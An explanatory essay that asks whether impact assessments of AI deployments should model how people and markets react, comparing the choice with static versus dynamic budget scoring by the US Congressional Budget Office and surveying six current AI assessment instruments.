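# Should AI deployment impact assessments model how people and markets react to the system?

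## What an impact assessment holds fixed

An impact assessment of an AI deployment is a structured, documented estimate of how putting an AI system into use will affect people. The practice comes from other fields. A US law of 1969 introduced environmental impact assessments, and *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) compares algorithmic impact assessments with these and with assessments for privacy, data protection, human rights and public budgets. Canada's government requires its agencies that use algorithms to complete a checklist version. Organisations elsewhere can follow ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), which is guidance from two international standards bodies.

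Anyone who writes an impact assessment has to decide how much of the world to treat as fixed. When an AI system is introduced, applicants learn what it rewards, staff come to rely on it, fraudsters probe it, employers cut or add jobs, and rival firms release their own products. An assessor can estimate the system's effect as if everyone carried on as before, or try to predict these responses and include them. The economists who estimate the cost of bills for the US Congress face the same choice, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

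### The parts of an assessment

An assessor has to specify the system, the people it affects, the state of the world without it, and a measure of harm or benefit. The system includes more than the model, and ISO/IEC guidance covers the system's purpose, intended and unintended uses, data, and the places and languages in which it will run. The affected people include those the system affects directly and others with an interest in it.

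Impact assessments nearly always measure a stand-in for something harder to observe. Watkins and colleagues distinguish the harms that people experience from the impacts that institutions can record and act on, and warn that the two can diverge. A city can estimate a building project's effect on its tax base far more easily than the effect on a neighbourhood's sense of community. Tests of AI models have the same weakness. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) scores language models on behaviour such as supporting a user's agency, but acknowledges that a pass does not show that users become more autonomous or less dependent. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues more broadly that the most informative measure of a deployed system is what happened to the people it scored, flagged or advised, and that such data does not yet exist.

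The effect of a system is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. The projected state of the world without the system is called the baseline. Before deployment, an assessor has to forecast both. Afterwards, even a full record of what happened to people covers only the world with the system, and the baseline remains, as Watkins and colleagues put it, an imagined world in which nobody deployed the system.

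A baseline projects what would happen without the change being assessed. In *Modeling the Federal Revenue Effects of Proposed Changes in Cigarette Excise Taxes* (2007), the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, who estimate the revenue from US tax bills, examined a bill that would have raised the federal tax from $0.39 to $1.00 a pack. They forecast that without the bill Americans would buy 18.2 billion taxed packs in fiscal year 2009 and 16.5 billion in 2017, because smoking was already declining. If the bill had passed, attributing the whole drop in sales between those years to the tax would have overstated its effect.

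The choice of baseline can determine an assessment's result before any modelling starts. In June 2025 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares cost estimates for Congress, reported two estimates for the tax section of a large bill. *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (Swagel, 2025) says the section would add nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits over 2025–2034 against the office's own baseline, but would reduce them by $0.3 trillion against the baseline the Senate was using. The bill extended tax cuts from 2017 that were about to lapse. *Dynamic Scoring in the Congressional Budget Process* (Lynch and Gravelle, 2023) explains that the office's baseline has to treat temporary tax cuts as ending on schedule, so extending them counts as a cost. The Senate's baseline assumed the cuts would continue, so extending them added no cost.

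### Three levels of estimate

Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office (2017), which estimates the cost of policy proposals for members of parliament, sorts a policy's effects into three layers that work equally well for an AI system. A static estimate assumes that everyone behaves as they did before the change; the office also calls this the "day after" impact. A behavioural estimate adds the direct responses of people and organisations but holds the wider economy fixed. A dynamic estimate also adds macroeconomic feedback, in which those responses change total output, employment, wages or interest rates, and these changes alter the original effect.

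The cigarette bill shows what each level adds. The static estimate assumes that smokers would still have bought 18.2 billion packs in 2009, so the extra 61 cents on each would have raised $11.1 billion. The Joint Committee on Taxation expected the higher price to leave 2.3 million fewer smokers. It expected the rest to buy about 381 taxed packs a year each rather than 400, partly because some would turn to untaxed ones. Sales would then fall to 16.3 billion packs, and gross receipts would be $16.3 billion, compared with $7.1 billion under the old rate. The behavioural estimate of the gain is therefore $9.2 billion, about a sixth less than the static one.

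The official figure was lower still, at $7.0 billion, because the staff deduct a standard 25% for lost income and payroll taxes. Smokers who pay more for cigarettes spend less on other things, which reduces incomes in other industries and the taxes collected on them. This deduction removes more than smokers' own reactions do, so the gap between $11.1 billion and $7.0 billion overstates the effect of those reactions. The Congressional Research Service (2007) made a similar point about an earlier proposal for a 50-cent rise. Simple multiplication suggested around $10 billion, but the projected gain was $6.7 billion, and the interaction with income tax was the most important reason for the difference.

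The Joint Committee on Taxation judged that a dynamic macroeconomic analysis would give essentially the same results, because the bill was tiny relative to the $13.2 trillion economy.

When Congress cuts a tax on wages, Lynch and Gravelle explain, a conventional estimate (the budget offices' name for a behavioural one) multiplies wages by the cut in the rate. It leaves out any extra hours that people choose to work, because extra hours raise total output. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a country's wages come to $1,000 billion and the rate drops from 20% to 18%. The conventional estimate of the cost is $20 billion. If people then work 1% more at the same pay, the additional $10 billion in wages brings in $1.8 billion of tax, and the cost falls to $18.2 billion. Total output is the boundary between the two levels, so a behavioural estimate includes a smoker who quits but not a worker who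 takes an extra shift.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Key Methods That CBO Used to Estimate the Macroeconomic Effects* (2026) describes feedback as a loop in which consumers and businesses change what they do, the economy grows or shrinks, and government revenue and spending change as a result. This feedback can worsen a policy's effect on the budget. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion* reports that, under the 2025 tax law, projected growth would reduce deficits by $280 billion over ten years, while higher interest rates would add $405 billion.

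The labels "static" and "dynamic" don't reliably show which reactions an estimate includes. The Joint Committee on Taxation described its cigarette estimate as "dynamic" because it counted smokers' reactions, but other people call the same kind of estimate "static", a usage that Lynch and Gravelle consider imprecise. It is safer to check which reactions the estimator included.

### When the missing reaction dominates

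In the American cigarette case, people's reactions made the estimated effect smaller but didn't change its direction. Australia's tobacco tax has fared much worse. Receipts peaked at A$16.3 billion in 2019–20, according to Michael West Media's *Budget takes $8.2b hit thanks to black market tobacco*. Shteyman's *Up in smoke* reported that the May 2026 budget forecast only A$4.1 billion for 2025–26, although the tax rate had kept rising. A static estimate multiplies the higher rate by unchanged sales, so it can only predict more revenue. Here it omits the black market, which the government believes now supplies more than half of all tobacco sold.

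That lesson may be smaller than it looks, because smoking was falling in Australia too. Receipts might have dropped somewhat without the tax rise, and nobody can observe by how much. But Shteyman names illicit sales as the main cause. A reaction can also outlast its cause. The same article quotes Lachlan Vass, a researcher at e61, who doubts that a tax cut alone would undo the damage now that illegal distribution networks are in place.

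An estimate that models behaviour can still hold some reactions fixed. In its current method for tobacco and vaping taxes, the Parliamentary Budget Office (2026) models consumers switching among eight types of product, four legal and four illicit. It assumes that about 75% of tobacco consumption is already illicit, at roughly 30% of the legal price. It also assumes that illicit sellers keep their prices the same whatever the government does, because it has too little information to support a better assumption. The office describes this as highly uncertain. Sellers could cut their prices to match a cheaper legal product, or raise them when the legal price goes up.

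An estimate also depends on the period it covers. The Parliamentary Budget Office gives the example of a planned cut in Australian company tax from 30% to 28%. The benefits to growth would have taken up to 25 years to arrive in full, and would then have recovered a little under half of the annual cost. Over the ten years of a normal costing, the direct cost dominates. A longer period can sometimes even reverse an effect. Baumgardner, Bilheimer and colleagues (2013), in *CBO's Analysis of the Budgetary Impact of Policies*, found that the better health produced by a 50-cent rise in the US cigarette tax would reduce deficits for roughly fifty years and then increase them, because people who live longer draw more from public programmes.

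### A benefits agency and its 20,000 errors

Consider a benefits agency, invented here together with all its numbers, that decides 1,000,000 claims a year. Its staff get 5% of them wrong, or 50,000. The agency is thinking of buying an AI system that proposes a decision on each claim, with human reviewers to check the proposals. In a test on last year's claims the AI errs on 6%, or 60,000. The reviewers correct half of those errors, which leaves 30,000 wrong decisions, or 3% of all claims. The static estimate of the benefit is

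50,000 − (60,000 × ½) = 20,000 fewer wrong decisions a year.

This example has all the parts of an assessment. The system is the AI together with its reviewers, and the affected people are the claimants. The measure is the number of wrong decisions, so a small overpayment counts the same as a refusal that leaves a family unable to pay its rent. The baseline is that staff would continue to get 5% of decisions wrong without the AI. If a training scheme already under way were going to reduce that to 4%, the benefit of the same system would be half as large, at 10,000 fewer wrong decisions.

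The figure of 20,000 also depends on several things staying put, none of which appears in the arithmetic.

| What the estimate holds fixed | The reaction it leaves out | Where the reaction would enter |
|---|---|---|
| The same claims | User adaptation: people apply more often, or word their claims to suit the AI | Behavioural estimate |
| The same vigilance | User adaptation by staff: reviewers come to trust the AI and check less | Behavioural estimate |
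| The same fraud | Attack: fraudsters look for false claims that the AI accepts | Behavioural estimate |
| The same labour market | Labour substitution: the agency employs fewer people to decide claims | Behavioural estimate |
| | Wider market adjustment: wages and jobs change elsewhere | Dynamic estimate |
| The same suppliers | Competitors' responses: other firms release similar systems, or would have done so anyway | Behavioural estimate, or the baseline itself |

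The last row complicates the choice of baseline. If a rival AI product would have reached the same claimants anyway, the world without this deployment would still include AI, and the baseline has to reflect that.

There are good reasons to stop at 20,000. The agency can calculate the figure from files it already holds, and another agency that follows the same steps can compare its own result. According to the Joint Committee on Taxation, predicting behaviour is often the hardest and slowest part of a revenue estimate, because staff must assign a probability and an amount to every plausible reaction. Tobacco tax estimators have decades of evidence, yet the Congressional Budget Office still cautions that future responses to a tax may differ from past ones. An agency with a new AI system may have no past responses to consult. Interested parties can also try to influence each added assumption.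 The Tax Policy Center's *What are dynamic scoring and dynamic analysis?* notes that advocates of a policy often hope dynamic scoring will make it easier to enact, and that their opponents fear it will.

However, leaving a reaction out amounts to estimating it at zero, which may be a bad estimate. The AI in the example makes more mistakes than the staff do, so the whole benefit comes from the reviewers. If they stopped catching errors altogether, the agency would make 60,000 wrong decisions a year, 10,000 more than without the AI. The forecast was 20,000 fewer. That case is extreme, and the agency may have good reason to expect nothing like it. For each reaction, the agency has to judge whether an uncertain estimate would be closer to the truth than zero, and by enough to justify the extra work and the extra room for manipulation.

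## How the US Congress handles the same choice for budget bills

Since 1997 the US House of Representatives has repeatedly changed its rules on how much of the economy its scorekeepers should hold fixed when estimating a bill's cost. For some bills, the scorekeepers have published estimates both with and without macroeconomic feedback. The dispute over these rules offers evidence on how much the feedback matters and how much trouble including it causes.

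### Who scores bills and what they count

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which began work in 1975, must produce a cost estimate, or score, for nearly every bill that a full committee of Congress approves. For tax bills, it must use revenue estimates from the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT). In *Dynamic Scoring*, Elmendorf (2015), who directed CBO for six years, says the office publishes 500 to 600 estimates in a typical year. The two offices also give committees thousands of private estimates. Scores matter because the budget committees rely on them to enforce the budget limits Congress has set for itself.

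*How Economists Can Help Inform Economic and Budget Analysis* (Kling and Williams, 2026) describes how CBO arrives at a score. Analysts translate a proposal, which is often ambiguous, into inputs for a model. They identify the main ways the proposal would affect the federal budget, estimate how people and organisations would respond, and consider how the outcome might differ. According to Elmendorf, the figure they publish is meant to be the mean of the possible outcomes.

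An ordinary score accounts for some changes in behaviour, though many people believe it doesn't. In 2014 Paul Ryan, then chair of the House Budget Committee, said that congressional rules "require that we don't take into consideration behavioral changes". The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a think tank that opposes dynamic scoring, corrected him in *Budget and Tax Plans Should Not Rely on "Dynamic Scoring"*. Fox Business' *Inside the CBO score that became ammo for both sides* repeated the mistake in 2025.

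An ordinary score accounts for changes in behaviour but holds total output fixed, as CBO's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms. When CBO and JCT first scored the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, they included shifts by employers between taxable and untaxed forms of pay but not, as Elmendorf points out, changes in how much employees would work.

A provision in H.R. 1, the House's 2025 tax and spending bill, shows the difference between CBO's conventional and dynamic estimates. It would have let builders pay a fee for faster environmental reviews and barred courts from hearing challenges to them. Kling and Williams explain that the conventional estimate covered the change in how long projects take to build. The dynamic estimate added the effects of faster building on investment, productivity and growth. CBO also considered whether opponents would sue under other laws instead,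 and made an indirect adjustment because it had no direct evidence.

CBO still leaves out some reactions that would not affect total output. Elmendorf says that analysts omit a response when they cannot tell from the evidence even which direction it would go, or when they lack the time to build a suitable model.

### The House rules since 1997

In January 1997 the House adopted its first rule on dynamic estimates. The rule allowed JCT to supply one for a tax bill that the majority leader had designated as major, and members could use it "for informational purposes only". JCT had just finished a year-long experiment in which economists ran different models on large changes to the tax code to find out whether the results were good enough for budgeting.

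In 2003 the House began requiring a macroeconomic analysis of every bill from Ways and Means, its tax-writing committee, that would amend the tax code. For most of these bills, the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) stated that the effects were too small to matter. For large bills it sometimes published a range of budget effects, but never a single figure. Lynch and Gravelle list five published analyses of particular bills between 2003 and 2014.

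In 2015 the House limited the requirement to "major" bills but extended it to mandatory spending, which covers benefit programmes that continue without an annual vote. A bill counts as major if its gross effect on the budget, before any macroeconomic feedback, reaches 0.25% of GDP (about $45 billion in 2015) in any one year. The chair of a budget or tax committee can also designate a bill as major.

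Because the test uses gross effects, tax rises and tax cuts in the same bill don't cancel out. In 2014 Dave Camp, then chair of Ways and Means, proposed a tax reform that JCT expected to raise only $3 billion over ten years. It cut tax rates and removed many deductions and credits, so a test based on the net effect would have missed it. But Elmendorf warns that the gross figure depends on how finely analysts divide up a bill.

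After the 2015 rule, the offices began publishing single figures. For the 2017 tax cuts, JCT averaged the results of three models, weighted 40%, 40% and 20%. It disclosed the weights but not each model's result, so readers could no longer see how far the models disagreed.

The House let the requirement lapse in 2019, when Democrats took control, and restored it in 2023 under a Republican majority. It still applies, but few bills trigger it. CBO cites two estimates it produced because of such rules, one in January 2016 for a bill to undo parts of the Affordable Care Act and one in 2025 for H.R. 1.

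### The case for counting growth

Supporters of dynamic scoring mainly argue that it is more accurate. Mankiw (2015), in *A Slippery New Rule for Gauging Fiscal Policy*, calls the assumption of unchanged GDP "patently false", since governments often cut taxes or raise spending in order to change output. Elmendorf adds that there is no clear rationale for which reactions conventional estimates include. If income tax rates rise, some people give more to charity because donations are deductible, and some people work less. A conventional estimate counts the extra donations but not the reduction in work.

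The omitted reactions can be large. In 2015 CBO and JCT estimated that repealing the Affordable Care Act would add $353 billion to deficits over ten years if repeal did not change the size of the economy. They also expected repeal to increase output, mainly because people would work more, and counting that effect lowered the estimate to $137 billion.

Nobody can easily check whether the lower figure was more accurate. Elmendorf concedes that Congress never passed many of the bills that CBO and JCT analysed, and that the laws it did pass were among many influences on the economy. The case for accuracy therefore rests on a judgement that the offices' methods reflect mainstream research.

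Some arithmetic shows how good an estimate of feedback has to be. Suppose, with made-up figures, that growth from a bill is equally likely to save the government $50 billion or $150 billion. A common measure of accuracy is the average squared error, which penalises large misses heavily. With amounts in billions:

- Leaving growth out means an estimate of 0. The average squared error is (50² + 150²) ÷ 2 = 12,500.
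- An estimate of 100, the true average, has an average squared error of (50² + 50²) ÷ 2 = 2,500.
- An inflated estimate of 250 has an average squared error of (200² + 100²) ÷ 2 = 25,000.

If the feedback has mean *m* and variance *v*, an estimate *g* has an average squared error of *v* + (*g* − *m*)². For an estimate of zero, this is *v* + *m*². Including feedback therefore improves accuracy only when the estimate has the right sign and is less than twice the true mean in magnitude.

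Lynch and Gravelle report that supporters also argue that, for consistency, the score Congress sees before it votes should include a bill's economic effects. CBO's baseline already includes a forecast of economic growth, and once a bill becomes law, CBO has to include the law's economic effects in the next baseline.

Opponents argue that holding GDP fixed for every bill is also consistent, because no bill then gains from a disputed assumption about growth. Lynch and Gravelle cite Mankiw for this point, although he credits the fixed-GDP assumption with "simplicity and transparency" and goes on to argue that it distorts comparisons. Mankiw compares a cut in corporate tax with a larger tax credit for children. The corporate tax cut would probably encourage growth, so it would cost less than its conventional score. Families gradually lose the child credit as they earn more, which discourages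 work, so that measure could cost more than its score. For this reason, supporters say that conventional scores are biased against bills designed to promote growth.

### Disagreement, delay and lost credibility

Camp's tax reform is the standard example of how widely model estimates can vary. JCT produced eight estimates using two models and several sets of assumptions. The estimated increase in output ranged from 0.1% to 1.6%, which would have raised between $50 billion and $700 billion in revenue over ten years.

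Part of the spread came from assumptions about what other institutions would do. In one model, the effects on growth were two to four times as large if the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, did nothing to restrain the extra demand. The other model simulates people who plan over their whole lives, and it cannot run if government debt grows without limit. JCT therefore had to assume that a later Congress would cut payments such as Social Security pensions, although Camp's plan contained no such cuts. Mankiw considers this a general problem, because the effect of a tax cut depends on how future governments make up the lost revenue, and analysts can do little more than guess at that.

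Supporters reply that the direction of an effect matters more than its size. Hodge's *Latest Critique of Dynamic Scoring Ring Hollow Against Actual Results* cites JCT's work on two bills in 2009. JCT found that temporary tax cuts would recover about 12% of their cost through growth, and that the taxes and subsidies in an early version of the Affordable Care Act would reduce output under each set of assumptions Hodge reports.

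Knowing the direction of an effect is useful, but a budget score has to give an amount. All eight estimates of Camp's plan had the same sign, but the highest was fourteen times the lowest. If the true figure was $50 billion, an estimate of $700 billion would have been much further off than an estimate of zero.

Elmendorf has a different answer to the objection about uncertainty. He argues that many conventional estimates are just as uncertain and rest on less research. CBO once reviewed studies of how much men and single women change their working hours when after-tax pay rises by 1% and their overall income stays the same. The results ranged from 0.04% to 0.84%. This disagreement is easy to see because many economists have studied the question, whereas CBO had much less evidence for many of the reactions in its conventional scores of the Affordable Care Act. Elmendorf's argument is a good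 reply to anyone who would exclude macroeconomic feedback merely because it is uncertain, but it doesn't show that adding another uncertain quantity to an already uncertain score will improve it.

Macroeconomic analysis also takes time, partly because it uses the conventional estimate as an input. Swagel (2025), CBO's director, asked the Senate for 15 more staff, nine of them to speed up analysis in several areas, including dynamic effects. CBO released its dynamic estimate of H.R. 1 on 17 June 2025, according to Fortune (2025), almost four weeks after the House passed the bill on 22 May. The amended bill became law on 4 July, but CBO did not publish estimates of that version with macroeconomic feedback until February 2026, seven months too late to influence the vote.

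The last objection is that dynamic scoring would damage trust in the scorekeepers. CBPP warned that politicians would choose the model with the most favourable results or pressure JCT, whose staff report to the chairs of the tax committees. Camp did publicise the highest of the eight estimates, which came from the model that assumed later spending cuts, even though JCT had cautioned that only the other model simulated the actual proposal.

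Elmendorf reports that in six years as CBO's director, nobody in authority in Congress tried to dictate an estimate or a modelling assumption. That is reassuring, but nearly all of his term came before the 2015 rule. The offices also lose trust over conventional scores. In June 2025 the White House press secretary called CBO "partisan and political", and the administration objected to its baseline. An AI company that assesses its own product would have similar reasons to prefer a flattering model, and it would have no independent office to choose the model instead.

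### Exceptions, conditions and separate reports

CBO relaxes the assumption of fixed output when keeping it would make a score absurd. In 2013 the Senate passed an immigration bill that would have added substantially to the US labour force. Holding total employment fixed would have meant assuming that every job an additional immigrant took left one fewer for somebody else. CBO and JCT therefore included the extra workers, their pay and the resulting taxes in the official score. They estimated that the bill would reduce deficits by about $200 billion in the first decade and $700 billion in the second. In a separate report, CBO estimated that further effects, including changes in productivity and interest rates, would make no net difference to deficits in the first decade but would reduce them by another $300 billion in the second.

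CBPP accepts this exception but denies that it was dynamic scoring, because a larger population affects the budget even if households and businesses behave as before. The reasoning behind the exception, that an estimator can't sensibly hold fixed what a proposal would change, applies well beyond immigration. For example, an assessment of an AI system sold to replace staff could hardly assume that employment stays the same.

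For other bills, Elmendorf would include macroeconomic effects in the official score if the bill is major and the offices treat spending the same way as taxes. If the offices lack the tools or time for a careful analysis, he would have them say so and leave the effects out.

Elmendorf rejects using a rule of thumb for smaller bills, though it would take less work. JCT compared three ways of cutting taxes by $500 billion and found that their effects on the economy differed greatly. A fixed rule would miss such differences, and the people who draft bills could learn to exploit it.

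Elmendorf's threshold for a major bill, 0.25% of projected output over the whole ten years, is also higher than the House's. It was about $575 billion in 2015, and only a few bills a year would reach it. Under his proposal, either the chair or the senior minority member of a budget committee could request a dynamic score for a smaller bill, while the House lets only chairs do so. The House rule also excludes annual appropriations, which make up about a third of federal spending other than interest.

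Another option is to keep macroeconomic effects out of the official score and publish them in a supplementary report. The score would then appear on time and use the same basis for every bill, and the report could give a range of estimates. CBPP prefers this approach. Elmendorf rejected it because he expected lawmakers to pay less attention to effects outside the official score and to find two documents harder to follow. CBO's dynamic scores already list the conventional cost, the feedback and the total separately, so readers can disregard the feedback.

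Camp's case somewhat weakens the argument for separate reports. JCT had published the full range of its eight estimates in a supplement, and Camp still quoted only the top of it. Keeping the estimates separate did protect the official score, which stayed at $3 billion. Publishing the full range also let critics see what Camp had left out, which a weighted average alone would have hidden. An AI assessment could likewise show the result with and without a disputed reaction.

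### What feedback did to the 2025 act

H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, combined large tax cuts with smaller spending cuts. According to Fox Business, Republicans often favour dynamic scoring because it can show tax cuts increasing growth. The budget plan behind the bill was based on the assumption that the bill would pay for itself.

*OBBBA Would Cost More on a Dynamic Basis, Says CBO*, by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), breaks down CBO's estimate for the version that the House passed. The conventional estimate was that the bill would add $2,416 billion to deficits over 2025–2034, before interest. CBO then added the feedback:

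1. It expected the bill to raise output by an average of 0.5%, which would bring in another $124 billion of revenue.
2. Spending other than interest would rise by $39 billion, so the net gain was $85 billion.
3. The interest rate on ten-year government bonds would be 0.14 percentage points higher on average. Higher rates would add $441 billion to the interest on debt that the government was going to owe anyway.

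The dynamic estimate was therefore

$2,416 billion − $85 billion + $441 billion = $2,772 billion.

The feedback made the bill about 15% more expensive.

Such a small rise in interest rates could outweigh the extra growth because the government owes so much. The American Action Forum puts projected federal debt at $30.1 trillion at the end of fiscal year 2025. An extra 0.14% on that amount comes to $42 billion a year, or about $420 billion over ten years. This is close to CBO's $441 billion, though the check is crude because the government refinances its debt only gradually and the total keeps growing.

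By convention, these figures exclude interest on the bill's additional borrowing. The table includes that interest and compares the House version with the law Congress eventually passed. The figures for the final law come from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget.

| Effect on deficits, 2025–2034 | House version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional estimate, with interest | +$2,967 billion | +$4.1 trillion |
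| Growth and related effects | −$85 billion | −$280 billion |
| Further interest costs from feedback | +$517 billion | +$405 billion |
| Dynamic estimate, with interest | +$3,399 billion | +$4.2 trillion |

Feedback raised the estimated cost of the House bill by $432 billion and of the final law by $125 billion. The two bills differed, and CBO developed some new methods for the later estimate, so the change between the columns doesn't measure an error. CBO (2026) estimates that the law adds $4.7 trillion to deficits over 2026–2035, including economic changes and interest.

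The estimate of growth was itself uncertain. In its February 2026 methods paper, the Congressional Budget Office explains that it first works out how much extra spending a policy causes directly. It assumes that households unable to borrow or save spend all of any additional income within the year. Other households spend only two cents for each extra dollar of lifetime income. CBO then multiplies the total by a demand multiplier, which captures how the initial spending spreads through the economy:

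change in output = direct change in demand × demand multiplier.

The central estimate of the multiplier over four quarters is 1.15, with a range of 0.38 to 1.90. An extra $100 billion of direct demand would therefore increase output by $115 billion in the first year, with a range of $38 billion to $190 billion. Elmendorf estimates that each additional dollar of output reduces the deficit by 20 to 25 cents. At 25 cents, the extra output would reduce the deficit by about $29 billion, with a range of roughly $10 billion to $48 billion.

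Some of this growth soon reverses. CBO expects the Federal Reserve to respond to the stronger demand, and the central multiplier falls to 0.50 over eight quarters. In later years the feedback depends mainly on how the law changes incentives to work and invest.

Including macroeconomic feedback can lower the estimated cost of a tax cut. Brookings notes that in 2015 the Joint Committee on Taxation expected feedback to reduce the cost of a two-year extension of expired tax cuts by more than $10 billion. Feedback can also add to a bill's estimated savings when the bill reduces government borrowing. According to Kling and Williams, H.R. 1's changes to food assistance would have reduced deficits by $353 billion, including $66 billion from macroeconomic effects such as lower interest rates.

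Other forecasters disagreed about whether feedback would raise or lower the cost of the House bill. The Budget Lab at Yale estimated that feedback would add $861 billion, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model estimated $411 billion. The Tax Foundation, which Hodge used to lead, estimated that feedback would save $895 billion on the tax provisions. CRFB attributes the disagreement to whether the estimates included the bill's effect on interest rates and interest costs. Every estimate that included these effects found that feedback made the bill more expensive, and the estimates that showed a saving counted only revenue.

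Hodge defended dynamic scoring by saying that models at least agree on the direction of an effect, but here the direction depended on whether the modeller included interest. If CBO's figure of $432 billion in extra cost is right, a conventional estimate, which adds no feedback, was wrong by that amount. The Tax Foundation's estimate, which added only the favourable feedback, was further off, by about $1.3 trillion, although it covered only the tax provisions.

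## What current AI impact assessments ask about reactions

People who assess an AI system usually work from a questionnaire or list of topics written by a legislature, government department or standards body. Six of these documents cover much of current practice. Most prompt the assessor to consider misuse, and two mention job losses or changes to jobs. None requires the assessor to estimate the system's effect on wages, prices or competing products.

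### Who has to assess what

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 27*, some organisations that use high-risk systems must assess the effect on fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination. The duty falls on public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. They must complete the assessment before they first use the system and send the results to a national regulator. It has six parts:

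- how the organisation will use the system
- for how long and how often
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

Nobody has to complete one of these assessments yet. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The European Commission announced a draft questionnaire on 16 November 2026 in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, with comments open until 15 January 2027. The draft follows the six parts above, and organisations will have to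 use the final version.

Canada's checklist, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, covers federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes the senior official in charge of the programme responsible for completing and publishing the assessment. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, departments should fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The answers place the project at one of four impact levels, which determine safeguards such as peer review and human involvement in decisions.

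The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to assess "high-impact" AI before they deploy it. The consultancy ML Strategies explains that this category includes AI whose output is a basis for decisions about civil rights, health and safety, or access to housing, credit and jobs. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, its data, its costs, and its potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, each agency's chief AI officer must ensure that the agency complies with the rules.

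The voluntary ISO/IEC standard includes guidance on when to carry out an assessment, who should approve it, and how to set thresholds for sensitive uses.

The EU has two more instruments for companies with a very wide reach. Developers of general-purpose AI models can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, and signatories assess risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks before and after release. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a signatory must also decide who within the company oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks those risks.

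The second is Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, which applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

### Misuse gets more attention than jobs

The table compares how the six instruments treat each kind of reaction.

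| Instrument | Adaptation by users and staff | Foreseeable misuse | Jobs | Wider market effects | Reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 27 | Not named, though human oversight must be described | Only through the developer's information | Not named | Not named | When a listed element changes |
| Canada's questionnaire | Not among the risk questions | One yes/no question | One yes/no question | Not named | On a schedule, and when the system's functions or scope change |
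| US memorandum M-25-21 | Not singled out | Not singled out | Not singled out | Not singled out | On a schedule the agency sets |
| ISO/IEC standard | Partly, under unintended uses | Yes | Named as a general concern | Effects on society in general terms | Yes, under monitoring and review |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Partly, through monitoring after release | Yes, in detail | Not singled out | Economic security is an example of a risk | Yes |
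| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Partly, because risks from how people use the service count | Yes, in detail | Not named | Not named | Every year, and before critical new features |

The two instruments for large companies treat misuse most thoroughly. Platforms must analyse how deliberate manipulation, fake accounts and automated exploitation affect each systemic risk. Signatories of the code consider how many malicious actors might misuse a model, what they could do and what motivates them. Canadian departments answer a single question about whether the system could be at "heightened risk" of exploitation by malicious actors, for example through fraud (Government of Canada, *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 2025).

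Article 27 requires organisations to describe how they will use the system in line with its intended purpose, but it doesn't mention misuse. They must also take account of the information the developer supplies, which under Article 13 of the Act has to cover risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A benefits agency would therefore learn about misuse mainly from the company that sold it the system. That company may know the model well but know little about how people cheat on benefit claims.

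Current impact assessments focus less on staff who stop checking the AI's work than on fraudsters. Article 27 requires a description of human oversight "according to the instructions for use". The invented benefits agency could meet this requirement by describing its reviewers' duties, and the description would be the same whether they corrected half of the AI's errors or none. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to rely too heavily on the output, but it doesn't require anyone to predict how vigilant a particular office will be after a year.

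The Canadian questionnaire is the most direct of the six about jobs. It asks whether the project will have "major impacts on staff, either in terms of their numbers or their roles", and it lists unions among the groups a department might consult. The introduction to the ISO/IEC standard includes "unwanted reductions in workforce" among the concerns about AI. The American memorandum covers AI that decides who gets a job, which is a separate issue from AI replacing workers.

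There is a reasonable case for leaving wages and prices out of most assessments, because one department's software purchase, like the cigarette bill, is tiny compared with a national economy. The omission is harder to defend for a general-purpose model that whole industries may adopt at about the same time. The six instruments also omit competitors' responses, although some AI developers have written clauses about rivals into their safety policies.

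Five of the six instruments include some form of regular or continuing review, which can partly make up for a failure to predict reactions. The exception is Article 27, which requires an organisation to update its assessment only if it considers that one of the listed elements has changed or gone out of date. If the agency's reviewers slowly became less careful, the agency might not notice that its description of oversight had become wrong, because nothing about the software or its purpose would have changed. Canada's scheduled reviews are better suited to such gradual changes. The government suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle many cases, affect many people or operate in a fast-changing environment.

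### Naming a reaction and estimating its size

An impact assessment can require the assessor to name a reaction ("Fraudsters may target the system"), estimate its size ("We expect between 2,000 and 6,000 additional false claims a year"), or both. Naming a reaction is enough to make someone think about safeguards, but the assessor needs an estimate to tell whether the reaction would cancel out the system's benefit.

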